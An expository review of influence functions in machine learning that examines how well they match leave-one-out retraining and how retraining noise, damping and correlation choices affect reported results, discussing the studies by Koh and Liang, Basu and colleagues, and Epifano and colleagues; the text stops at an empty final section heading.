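# Influence functions and noisy retraining benchmarks: where the failures come from

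## Influence functions and the retraining test

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained machine-learning model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. The idea came from robust statistics, the study of how far a result depends on individual data points, in the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They used it to trace predictions to training images and to find mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, cite its later use on a language model with 52 billion parameters.

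Anyone with enough computing power can check the estimate directly by deleting the example and retraining the model. The estimate and the retraining result usually agree for simple models but often disagree for deep neural networks, as Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Later researchers argued that part of the mismatch comes from the retraining test itself. Two training runs on identical data already give different models, and this variation can hide the small effect of removing one example among many thousands. Working out how much of the mismatch comes from the estimate and how much from the test requires understanding what the formula assumes and what retraining measures.

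### The leave-one-out effect

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make its loss small. The loss is a score for how wrong the model is on an example. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with weights θ. Let θ̂ be the weights after training on all n examples, and θ̂₋z the weights after training on everything except z. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of z on a test example t is

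LOO effect = L(t, θ̂₋z) − L(t, θ̂)

A positive value means that the loss on t rose once z was gone, so z had been helping.

Computing the exact effect of removing each of n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. For the 55,000 images of handwritten digits that Koh and Liang used, that would be 55,001 runs. The survey also notes that the definition of influence assumes training is deterministic, so that the same data always gives the same weights. Modern training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so each example has both a run-specific effect, with those random choices held fixed, and an expected effect, averaged over them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that conventional methods aim to estimate the expected effect.

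### From deletion to a derivative

Deleting an example is an all-or-nothing change, and calculus needs a smooth one. So give example z a small extra weight ε in the training objective:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here R is the average loss over all n training examples. At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting z from the training set.

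At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiate this with respect to ε, set ε to 0, and write H for the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂:

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated shift in the weights when z goes. The chain rule turns that into a shift in the test loss:

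estimated LOO effect = (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The signs are confusing because Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of *adding* weight to z, which has the opposite sign to the effect of removing it. Under their convention, a positive score marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

The gradient of z measures how strongly that example pushes the weights, and in which direction. The gradient of t measures how much a shift in the weights affects the test example. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in each direction. The other training examples keep the weights from moving far in sharply curved directions, so removing a point moves the weights furthest in flat ones, as *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*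 (2026) shows for a class of simpler models.

Koh and Liang tested whether the Hessian is needed, using a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. But many of the images that were actually harmful had the same label as the test image.

### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the training loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. H then has an inverse, and retraining reaches the same minimum from any starting point. Neural networks have many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point. The derivative describes only how the minimum the model has already reached shifts. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that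 the formula corresponds more naturally to warm-start retraining, which continues from the trained weights, than to training from scratch.

The derivation assumes full convergence, where the slope of the loss is zero, but engineers usually stop training a network before that point. Removing an example and training further then combines the effect of the missing example with that of the extra training. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, one step of Newton's method (a standard optimisation step that uses curvature) splits into a part that is the same for every example z and a part that the influence function tracks. The shared part need not change how the examples rank.

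Influence functions use a derivative, which describes an infinitesimal change, to approximate the finite change of deleting an example. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) separates this into two linear approximations, one for how the weights move and one for how the test quantity responds. Both are usually good for a single example in a large dataset, but they get worse as the example's effect on the model grows.

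When the first two assumptions fail, H can have directions of zero or negative curvature. H may then have no inverse, or the inverse may push the estimate in the wrong direction. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number γ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. With γ = 0.01, the inverse for a direction with curvature 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99, while the inverse for a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91. Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature.

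Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to penalising distance from the trained weights, so the formula now describes a model kept close to those weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that the right value of γ is also hard to find, because there may be no reference answer to tune it against. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, still lists the standard repairs among the things that move the estimate away from the LOO effect.

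### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model with one weight θ predicts the same value for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With loss ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for example z is 4 − z. The formula therefore predicts that removing z shifts the mean by (4 − z)/5, while the exact shift is (4 − z)/4. The last two columns are for the loss on a test value of 2.

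| Number removed | Shift in mean, estimated | Shift in mean, exact | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.75 | +1.20 | +1.78 |
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.20 | −1.50 | −2.40 | −1.88 |

With five numbers, every estimated shift in the mean is a fifth too small. With 55,000, it would be too small by one part in 55,000. For the test loss, the estimate is too small for 1, 2 and 3 and too large for 10, because the straight-line approximation doesn't account for the loss flattening near its minimum.

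If influence functions underestimate every point's effect by the same factor, the ranking of points doesn't change. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, explain why the factor is not always the same. In linear regression, the exact effect of removing a point equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how unusual its input is. In the example of the mean, every point has leverage 1/5. Now fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 4), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The best slope is 1. The influence function predicts that removing (1, 4) changes the slope by −0.50 and removing (2, 1) changes it by +0.33. The exact changes are −0.60 and +1.00. The point (2, 1) has leverage 2/3, so the influence function misses two thirds of its effect and wrongly ranks (1, 4) as the most influential point, even though the fit involves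 no randomness.

### Koh and Liang's test

Researchers evaluate an estimator by comparing its predictions with retraining results for many removed examples and reporting a correlation. The Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. It ignores scale, so the estimated shifts in the mean above have a correlation of exactly 1 even though they are a fifth too small. For the test loss, the Pearson correlation is 0.98. The Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only how well the order matches. For the test-loss estimates, it is 1.

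The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation matters. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper on checking cheap measurements against an expensive standard, includes two variables whose ranks match perfectly but whose Pearson correlation is only 0.78. It also warns that one or two outliers can severely distort Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation is weak when many effects are close to zero, because tiny errors then reshuffle their ranks.

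Koh and Liang chose a test image that the model had misclassified and computed the influence of every training image on its loss. They selected the training images with the largest influence, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. Then they plotted the actual change in loss against the predicted change.

Their first model was logistic regression, a simple classifier, with 7,840 weights and a penalty on large weights, trained on ten classes of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential images, predictions and retraining "matched closely"; the paper shows this in a scatter plot and gives no coefficient. This agreement is expected in theory because the training loss is strictly convex, with one minimum, and removing one of 55,000 examples is a small change.

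The harder case was a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which Koh and Liang trained on a tenth of the data for 500,000 steps. It had still not converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative curvature in places, so they used damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed the image and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

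That figure is good evidence that the formula can work when its assumptions fail, but several choices in the experiment favoured the formula. The network was tiny even for 2017. Retraining was warm-start, the version closest to what the formula describes. The 100 images were the ones the estimator had ranked highest, so their effects were likely to be large and easy to measure. A set that mixes strongly helpful and strongly harmful images can also produce a high Pearson correlation even if the estimator gets only the signs right. The test would have excluded any image whose influence the formula wrongly put near zero.

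More recent work has tried to close that gap. *LoRIF* (2026), for instance, includes a test that selects the 50 examples for removal at random, before computing any scores. It repeats every comparison over 50 seeds, for 2,550 training runs in all.

### Three sources of a low correlation

If such a test on a larger network gives a correlation of 0.2, one explanation is a bad influence estimate. The regression with three points is an example. Koh and Liang found another when they applied the formula to a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp kink. The second derivative of that loss doesn't reflect how close a training point is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects. Computing influence with a smoothed version of the loss brought the Pearson correlation to 0.95. The weights and the retraining results stayed the same, so the error was entirely in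 the estimate, and more retraining runs would not have fixed it.

The retraining measurement can also be noisy. If changing the seed moves the test loss more than removing one example does, a single retraining run mostly reflects the seed, and even a perfect estimator scores badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this noise accounts for much of the trouble with leave-one-out (LOO) tests, which they call noisy but "not broken". Averaging over runs helps, but slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

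The last possibility is that the formula and retraining correctly measure different things. A damped influence function describes a small adjustment near the current weights. Retraining from scratch can end far from those weights, even with unlimited averaging and an exact Hessian. Bae and colleagues take this view of neural networks. They found that influence estimates that matched LOO retraining poorly closely matched the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. If this view is right, the correlation should rise when the retraining procedure changes, for example to a warm start.

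## The experiments that found influence functions fragile

Koh and Liang had tested only a very small neural network, which left open whether influence functions work for networks of ordinary size. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (ICLR 2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi ran the retraining test on datasets ranging from Iris, with 150 flowers, to ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs. The formula's estimates mostly agreed less with the retraining results as the datasets got larger.

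The researchers started with four possible causes of failure: retraining might settle in a different minimum, sharp curvature might make the linear approximation inaccurate, the inverse Hessian might take too much computation to calculate accurately, and the shape of the loss might differ between types of network. Only the first concerns the retraining side of the comparison. They began to seriously suspect retraining noise only when they reached ImageNet.

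### Iris, with the exact Hessian

Networks for Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, can be small enough that the full Hessian is easy to compute. Basu, Pope and Feizi trained theirs for 60,000 steps, using all the training data at every step. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and the 16.6% of training flowers (at most 25) with the most influence on it. They then removed each of these training flowers in turn and continued training from the existing weights for 7,500 steps.

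The experiments first varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a network with one layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The penalty adds upward curvature to the loss in every direction, which brings the loss closer to the bowl shape the formula assumes. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse, so the experiments added damping of 0.001. That much damping multiplies the gradient in a completely flat direction by 1,000, whether or not 7,500 steps of training would move the weights that far. The weight changes the formula predicted were much further from the real ones without weight decay.

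Influence estimates were also less accurate for larger networks. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were much worse for an eight-layer network than for a shallow one. The sharpest curvature of the loss rose steadily with depth, and beyond five layers the predicted and actual sizes of the weight changes no longer matched well. Basu, Pope and Feizi suggest that the sharper curvature and the mismatch are connected, since a straight-line approximation holds over a shorter distance where the loss bends more sharply.

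Iris is the paper's best evidence that the estimator itself can fail, because the experiment involves very little randomness. Every retraining run started from the same weights and used all its training data at every step, so data order couldn't vary between runs. The extra 7,500 steps may have changed the test loss slightly on their own, but the change would have been nearly the same for every removed flower, and a constant shift doesn't change a correlation.

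They also computed the scores by stochastic estimation, which builds up the inverse Hessian from randomly sampled training examples. Large networks need an approximation of this kind. These scores agreed less well with retraining than the exact ones did, and the gap was wider in deeper networks. Since both sets of scores were compared with the same retraining results, the additional error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

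### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Basu, Pope and Feizi next tested a close copy of Koh and Liang's small convolutional network, with about 2,600 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For each of several test images with high loss, they removed, one at a time, the 100 training images with the highest influence scores and 100 around the 30th percentile. With weight decay, the estimates for the top images agreed well with retraining, as Koh and Liang had found, but the estimates for the images around the 30th percentile agreed much less well. Without weight decay, agreement was poor for both groups. Agreement also fell when the weight decay was stronger than 0.01.

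They concluded that influence estimates are accurate only for the most influential examples. But the images at the 30th percentile had small, closely spaced scores, so their true effects were probably small too, and a little retraining noise would be enough to scramble their order. The description of the experiment mentions only one retraining run per removed image, which isn't enough to determine whether the estimates were inaccurate or the noise hid their accuracy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found, with a different estimator and a small network, that a leave-one-out correlation rose from near zero to nearly 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

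The main experiment used six networks on the full MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks were the small network, LeNet (an early design with 44,000 weights), two VGG networks and two ResNets. For each network, Basu, Pope and Feizi picked the test images with the highest and the median loss. For each test image, they took the 40 training images that the formula ranked as most influential and removed them one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the existing weights for 6% of the original number of steps, the same share that Koh and Liang had used.

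The table gives Spearman correlations for five of the six networks.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image, weight decay | MNIST, median-loss image, weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image, weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not run | not run |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
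| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

For the highest-loss image, with weight decay, the correlation falls from each network to the next on both datasets. But for the median-loss image on MNIST, it is high for the small network and low for all the others. Pearson correlations are often higher than Spearman correlations. LeNet's were 0.83 and 0.51 on MNIST, perhaps because a few images had large effects. Basu, Pope and Feizi prefer Spearman because people who use influence functions mostly want the right ranking.

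The case for weight decay is weaker here than on Iris. Weight decay improved the results for LeNet on CIFAR-10, but the results for VGG-13 and ResNet-18 were better without it. The abstract claims only that weight decay matters "for certain network architectures and datasets", and the table doesn't support a stronger claim.

The same large networks scored higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Basu, Pope and Feizi think this is because the networks have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, a harder task. Another possible reason is that one digit among thousands of similar digits has little effect on the network. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that networks memorise individual examples much less on MNIST than on more varied image sets, and attributed this to its low variety and many examples per class. If the true effects are smaller on MNIST, the same amount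 of retraining noise lowers the correlation more.

### ImageNet and the control run

Basu, Pope and Feizi trained a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million weights on ImageNet. The right class was among its top five predictions for 92.302% of test images. They picked two test images at random, a kit fox with a loss of 2.634 and a gila monster with a loss of 0.081. For each test image, they selected the 50 most influential training images and retrained the model without each one in turn. Each retraining continued from the trained weights for two more epochs (passes through the training data), about 5% of the original training time.

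For both test images, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15. Some of the top-ranked training images made sense, such as red wolves and dingos for the kit fox and banded geckos for the gila monster, but an African elephant also ranked high for the kit fox, and a stingray for the gila monster.

Basu, Pope and Feizi doubted that removing one of 1.2 million training images could change the model enough to measure, so they ran a control, training for the same two extra epochs without removing anything. Accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, but one of the two test losses fell by 0.679 and the other rose by 0.066.

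The loss that fell by 0.679 must be the kit fox's, because the gila monster's loss was only 0.081 and a loss can't go below zero. If the loss is the usual one for a classifier, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, then the network's probability for the kit fox rose from about 7% to about 14%, and its probability for the gila monster fell from about 92% to about 86%. Both changes happened without any change to the training data.

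A single image is unlikely to have an effect of that size. Two epochs contain 2.4 million image presentations, and removing one image removes two of them. Feldman and Zhang estimated the effect of individual images by training 2,000 ImageNet networks on random subsets of the data. They found 1,641 pairs of same-class images in which a training image that the networks had partly memorised raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved only 2.92% of the test images. A test image picked at random, like the kit fox, most likely has no training image with so large an effect on it.

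Drift like that in the control run lowers the correlation only to the extent that it varies between runs, and on Iris it was nearly the same in every run. If the true effects of the 50 images differ by about 0.01 while the drift varies by about 0.1 from run to run, ranking the images by measured effect mostly ranks them by drift. How much the correlation falls depends on the ratio of the drift's variance to the variance of the true effects. A single control run can't measure that ratio, because it doesn't show how much the drift varies. Basu, Pope and Feizi do report "high variability" among their retraining results.

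Other experiments make large differences between runs plausible. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice with every random choice held fixed. The only difference was one weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, the networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85%. Both ended near 90%, but over many runs the tiny change produced roughly as much variation as a new seed did. Removing a training image changes the weights by far more than that, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that retraining isolates the effect of the removal. Single-layer models didn't behave this way in their tests, which may partly explain why Koh and Liang's influence estimates for logistic regression agreed so well with retraining.

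Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-weight result but found that it depended on how long the networks were trained. Jordan also trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, yet 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. The ImageNet control run similarly had steady overall accuracy but large changes on single images.

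These comparisons probably overstate the noise in the ImageNet test. Summers and Dinneen found that the variation shrinks gradually as runs share more of their training, and the ImageNet runs shared about 95% of theirs. Still, one run per image is very few. Feldman and Zhang estimate that it takes on the order of 100 runs to measure one image's effect on the chance of a correct answer to within 0.1.

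Basu, Pope and Feizi also checked whether they had stopped training too early, which would leave the gradient far from zero. The gradient norm was 20.18 for their network and 15.89 for a standard pre-trained ResNet-50, so their network was about as well trained as the standard one. They concluded that the retraining results were noisy, and suggested removing groups of images to get a more reliable reference.

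### Evidence that noise is not the whole explanation

Removing a group of images should help if noise is the main problem, because the effect of the removal grows with the size of the group while the noise stays about the same. If the effects of individual images are independent, the total effects of random groups of 100 have ten times the standard deviation of the effects of single images.

Basu, Pope and Feizi tried this in a preliminary experiment, and the correlations stayed low. Across group sizes, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 for ResNet-18 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. If noise were the only cause, we would expect higher correlations, at least for the larger groups.

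An influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, and the linear approximation gets worse as the weights move further. On Iris, where there was almost no noise, the estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for large ones. The low correlations for ResNet-18 therefore suggest that the estimator is inaccurate, but part of its error may come from group size and would not affect estimates for single images.

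Basu, Pope and Feizi also compared warm-start retraining with training from scratch and got similar results. The comparison was coarse, because it looked at distances between weights, which don't show how the test losses would rank. The two procedures could also look alike if both are noisy enough to hide the effect of one image. All the correlations above came from warm-start retraining, so the gap that Bae and colleagues describe between the formula and training from scratch can't explain why those correlations were low.

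### How many points each finding rests on

The best-supported finding is that influence functions work on small networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the small-network test on a tenth of MNIST with eight test images spread over the range of losses, and got a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the correlations over eight test images were only 0.15 and 0.11, so the gap between small and large networks does not come from one unusual test image. They also trained the small network and LeNet from several starting weights, and the correlations varied little.

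The ranking of the larger networks is much less certain. A Spearman correlation of 0.22 from 40 images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, while the small network's 0.87 has an interval of about 0.76 to 0.93. ResNet-50's correlation is clearly lower than the small network's, but the table can't show that it is lower than VGG-13's.

The choice of test image adds more uncertainty. For the small network on a tenth of MNIST, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, a wider spread than the gap between LeNet and ResNet-50. The image with the highest loss can also differ between networks, so the comparison may change the image along with the architecture.

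Choosing the 40 training images by their estimated influence has the same drawback as it does in Koh and Liang's test, and it also favours images whose influence the formula overestimates. The random-removal test in *LoRIF* avoids this, and it averages the correlation over 487 test queries instead of one or two.

The claim about depth depends mostly on Iris. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the deeper networks also had more weights and were probably more sensitive to small changes in training, so the experiments don't show which of these lowered the correlation. On Iris, where noise is not a plausible cause, depth and width each made the estimates worse, but each correlation comes from one test flower and at most 25 training flowers. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and questioned the validation procedure.

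The ImageNet finding has the weakest support, since it comes from two test images and 100 retraining runs. The control run weakens it further, because even a perfect estimator could score a correlation below 0.15 if the drift varied enough between runs.

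## A replication that blames the validation procedure

In a study published in *Neural Networks*, Epifano and colleagues examined how much of the fragility finding depended on running each experiment only once. They trained every Iris network 50 times and ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests ten times. Scores did not fall significantly as the Iris networks grew, but the larger image networks scored as badly as before. Epifano and colleagues blamed the way researchers validate influence functions, arguing that the earlier work lacked repeats and statistical tests, that Spearman correlation can be high even when the match is poor, and that warm-start retraining is unstable on larger datasets.

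### Fifty networks of each size

Epifano and colleagues tested width by varying the number of units in networks with one hidden layer, and depth by varying the number of layers in networks with five units per layer. They trained the networks with and without weight decay. They also tried two methods that should make training less sensitive to the starting weights: stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training, and Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of values for each weight. They then removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, one at a time, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss for the hardest test flower.

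They compared the network sizes with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce, given the scatter within the groups. Neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the Spearman correlation. In the original experiment, the correlation had dropped from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network widened.

A non-significant result doesn't show that size has no effect. The size of the drop it can rule out depends on how much the correlation varies between repeats. If the standard deviation for one size were 0.3, the average of 50 repeats would be accurate to within about 0.08, so the test would almost certainly detect a true drop of 0.26 but would usually miss a drop of 0.05. Analysis of variance also ignores the order of the sizes, so it is less sensitive to a steady decline than a trend test. The experiment is decent evidence against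 a drop as large as the original one, but weak evidence against a small one.

The original drop from 0.82 to 0.56 was uncertain, because each correlation came from 25 flowers and a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Basu, Pope and Feizi saw the correlation fall consistently with width, which makes chance less likely, but they ran no statistical test, and the criticism is fair for Iris. It is less fair to the paper as a whole, because they trained two small MNIST networks from several starting weights. They also trained LeNet with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, and got a Pearson correlation of 0.72 ± 0.04 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11.

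The replication's statistics contain errors. Epifano and colleagues give p > 0.5 for every test in their text but p > 0.05 in the caption of the matching figure. They ran eight tests, one each for width and depth in four types of model. If size had no effect and the tests were independent, each p-value would have an even chance of exceeding 0.5, and all eight would do so only about once in 256 times, so 0.05 is probably the right figure. In the same caption, they call the Bayesian networks "significantly better" than the others in almost all cases but report no significant difference for any type of model.

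Their argument about curvature has a similar contradiction. They write that the sharpest curvature rose with width and depth while the correlation held steady, so sharp curvature can't be the cause of the poor estimates. But the caption for those results reports no difference in curvature between sizes. Basu, Pope and Feizi had more direct evidence for a link. When they raised weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075, the curvature of their deeper networks fell and the Spearman correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.72. Weight decay changes more than curvature, though, so neither experiment settles the question.

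### Scores from the last layer only

Epifano and colleagues computed influence from the last layer's weights alone, and on Iris they also retrained only that layer. This matters more than the number of repeats. A network with its earlier layers frozen is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, as Koh and Liang note about an image network they froze the same way. Its training loss is convex, and influence functions were already known to work in that case. Extra width or depth changes only the inputs to that regression.

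So the lack of a size effect on Iris is close to what the theory predicts and doesn't contradict the original result. Basu, Pope and Feizi describe retraining the model and don't mention frozen layers. They found that the weight changes the formula predicted differed more from the real ones as depth grew, and a test that freezes most of the weights can't reproduce that failure.

Bae and colleagues provide better evidence against the depth claim. They trained networks of different depths on a tenth of MNIST and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the sources of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. They measured disagreement by how far apart the networks' outputs were, rather than by rank correlation over removed examples, but they didn't restrict the comparison to the last layer.

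### The larger networks still fail

Epifano and colleagues used LeNet, VGG-13 and a small fully connected network for MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with weight decay. They followed the original warm-start procedure, removing 40 training images for the test image with the highest loss. Over ten repeats, only the small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. The Bayesian networks, which had looked best on Iris, were no better than the others here.

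This agrees with the original paper's main finding, with lower correlations on some networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported Spearman correlations above 0.6 for LeNet and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10. If repeating the experiment had been enough to remove the fragility, the scores on these networks should have risen.

Restricting the formula to the last layer may instead explain why the scores fell. LeNet's last layer has 850 of its roughly 44,000 weights. If retraining changes all the weights, the formula leaves out the removed image's effect through the other 98%. Epifano and colleagues don't say whether they froze the earlier layers in these tests. If they did, the problem was nearly ideal for the estimator and the low scores point towards the retraining runs, but if they didn't, the low scores may come from the estimator being incomplete.

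They credit the last-layer practice to Koh and Liang, who did train only the last layer of a large image network. But Koh and Liang's retraining test used a small convolutional network whose Hessian had negative curvature. The last layer alone can't have negative curvature under the usual classification loss, so that test must have covered more of the network.

### A good Spearman score for a bad match

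Epifano and colleagues argue that Spearman correlation can mislead because the relationship between predicted and actual changes in loss isn't always monotonic (steadily rising or falling). They illustrate this with two plots that both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. In one, for an Iris network with five hidden units, the predicted and actual changes follow each other closely apart from scale. In the other, for an MNIST network with 128 units, they clearly don't. Epifano and colleagues also report the absolute value of the correlation, which hides whether the predicted order was right or reversed.

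A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that removing each of five images raises the test loss by 0.50, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and that the formula predicts 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The predicted order is correct, so the Spearman correlation is 1, even though the most important estimate is ten times too small. The Pearson correlation is 0.74, which at least reflects the error. But neither correlation would change if every prediction were 0.03 lower, even though two of the five would then have the wrong sign.

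The criticism of Spearman correlation is correct, but it does little to defend influence functions. Spearman correlation can give a bad match a good score, which makes the estimator look better than it is. The fragility claim rests on low scores, which this flaw can't produce. Basu, Pope and Feizi also reported Pearson correlations throughout, and for ResNet-50 with weight decay, on the highest-loss image, these were only 0.24 on MNIST and 0.46 on CIFAR-10. If anything, the criticism is a reason to doubt the good results for small networks.

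Whether a ranking is enough depends on what people do with the scores. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence. This found the wrong labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss, and the checker never needed to know how large any effect was. Sindlinger and colleagues go further and scale every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. They then look only at the highest-ranked sentences out of about five million.

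Even for a search like this, Spearman correlation isn't quite the right measure. It counts a swap between the 30th and 31st images as much as a swap between the first and second, but someone who reads ten results cares only about which images reach the top ten.

Other uses need the sizes of the influence scores. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. A ranking would have put the four first without showing how far they stood apart from the other patients. Paying people for their data, which Sindlinger and colleagues list among the applications, also requires sizes, as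 does adding up scores to predict the effect of removing a group.

### Jumps in the test loss

Epifano and colleagues examined warm-start retraining by plotting the loss on the test example after each epoch. The curve settled smoothly for the small Iris network but made sharp jumps for the 128-unit MNIST network, which they take as a sign that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. The influence function describes a small shift of that minimum, so a network that has moved to a different one doesn't test it fairly.

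The curves show that the measured effect on MNIST depends on when retraining stops, which is a real weakness in a benchmark. They are weaker evidence that the network left its minimum. The plot follows only the test image with the highest loss, and a small movement of the weights can change the loss on such an image a lot. The training loss would have been a more direct check. The jumps could also come from restarting the optimiser, since a learning rate that had fallen during the original training may have gone back up. A control run that continued training on all the images would have shown whether removing the image contributed to the jumps. The original paper included such a run, but only for ImageNet.

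Epifano and colleagues also object that nobody had shown warm-start retraining to be equivalent to training from scratch on large datasets. They cite Koh and Liang for the equivalence, but Koh and Liang retrained their small convolutional network only from its trained weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi did compare the two procedures and got similar correlations. If that is right, training from scratch wouldn't raise the low scores. Bae and colleagues later got quite different results from the two procedures for some networks. On AlexNet, an image network, the Spearman correlation was 0.58 for warm starts and −0.08 for training from scratch. Those figures come from only 20 removed examples, so they cast doubt on the original comparison but don't refute it.

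Retraining for less time may be a better response to the jumps. Epifano and colleagues describe retraining until convergence, but according to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), influence functions can in general predict only what happens during a limited amount of further training on the changed data. Longer retraining moves the network out of the range where the prediction should hold. On this view, a short warm start is the right test, and the MNIST curves are a reason to avoid long ones.

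### What the repeats leave unmeasured

The 50 Iris repeats and the ten on the larger datasets measure how much the correlation varies between trained networks. Epifano and colleagues don't measure how much the effect of removing a given image varies when the same network is retrained with different seeds. If that variation is large, every repeat gives a correlation that is too low, and averaging ten of them gives a more precise estimate of the same low value.

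This hardly matters on Iris, where retraining involved little randomness, but it does on MNIST, where the jumps appeared. Ten repeats with 40 removals each take 400 retraining runs. The same 400 runs on a single network would have allowed ten seeds for each removed image, enough to roughly estimate the noise and how much the 40 true effects vary.

Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find exactly where or why the validation procedure breaks down, but they still conclude that there is no evidence that influence functions' explanations are inaccurate. This conclusion goes too far. The original Iris tests found large errors with almost no retraining noise, and Epifano and colleagues' own Iris estimates were better for networks with regularisation such as weight decay.

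The replication comes closest to the noise problem in its discussion of dataset size. Removing one flower from Iris changes the weight on the training data by 1/150, while removing one MNIST image changes it by 1/60,000, 400 times less. The replication suggests that the formula may not be precise enough to predict such small effects and that adding second-order terms could help. But a linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, so in this respect a larger dataset should make the benchmark less reliable, not the formula less accurate.

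## How retraining noise lowers the measured correlation

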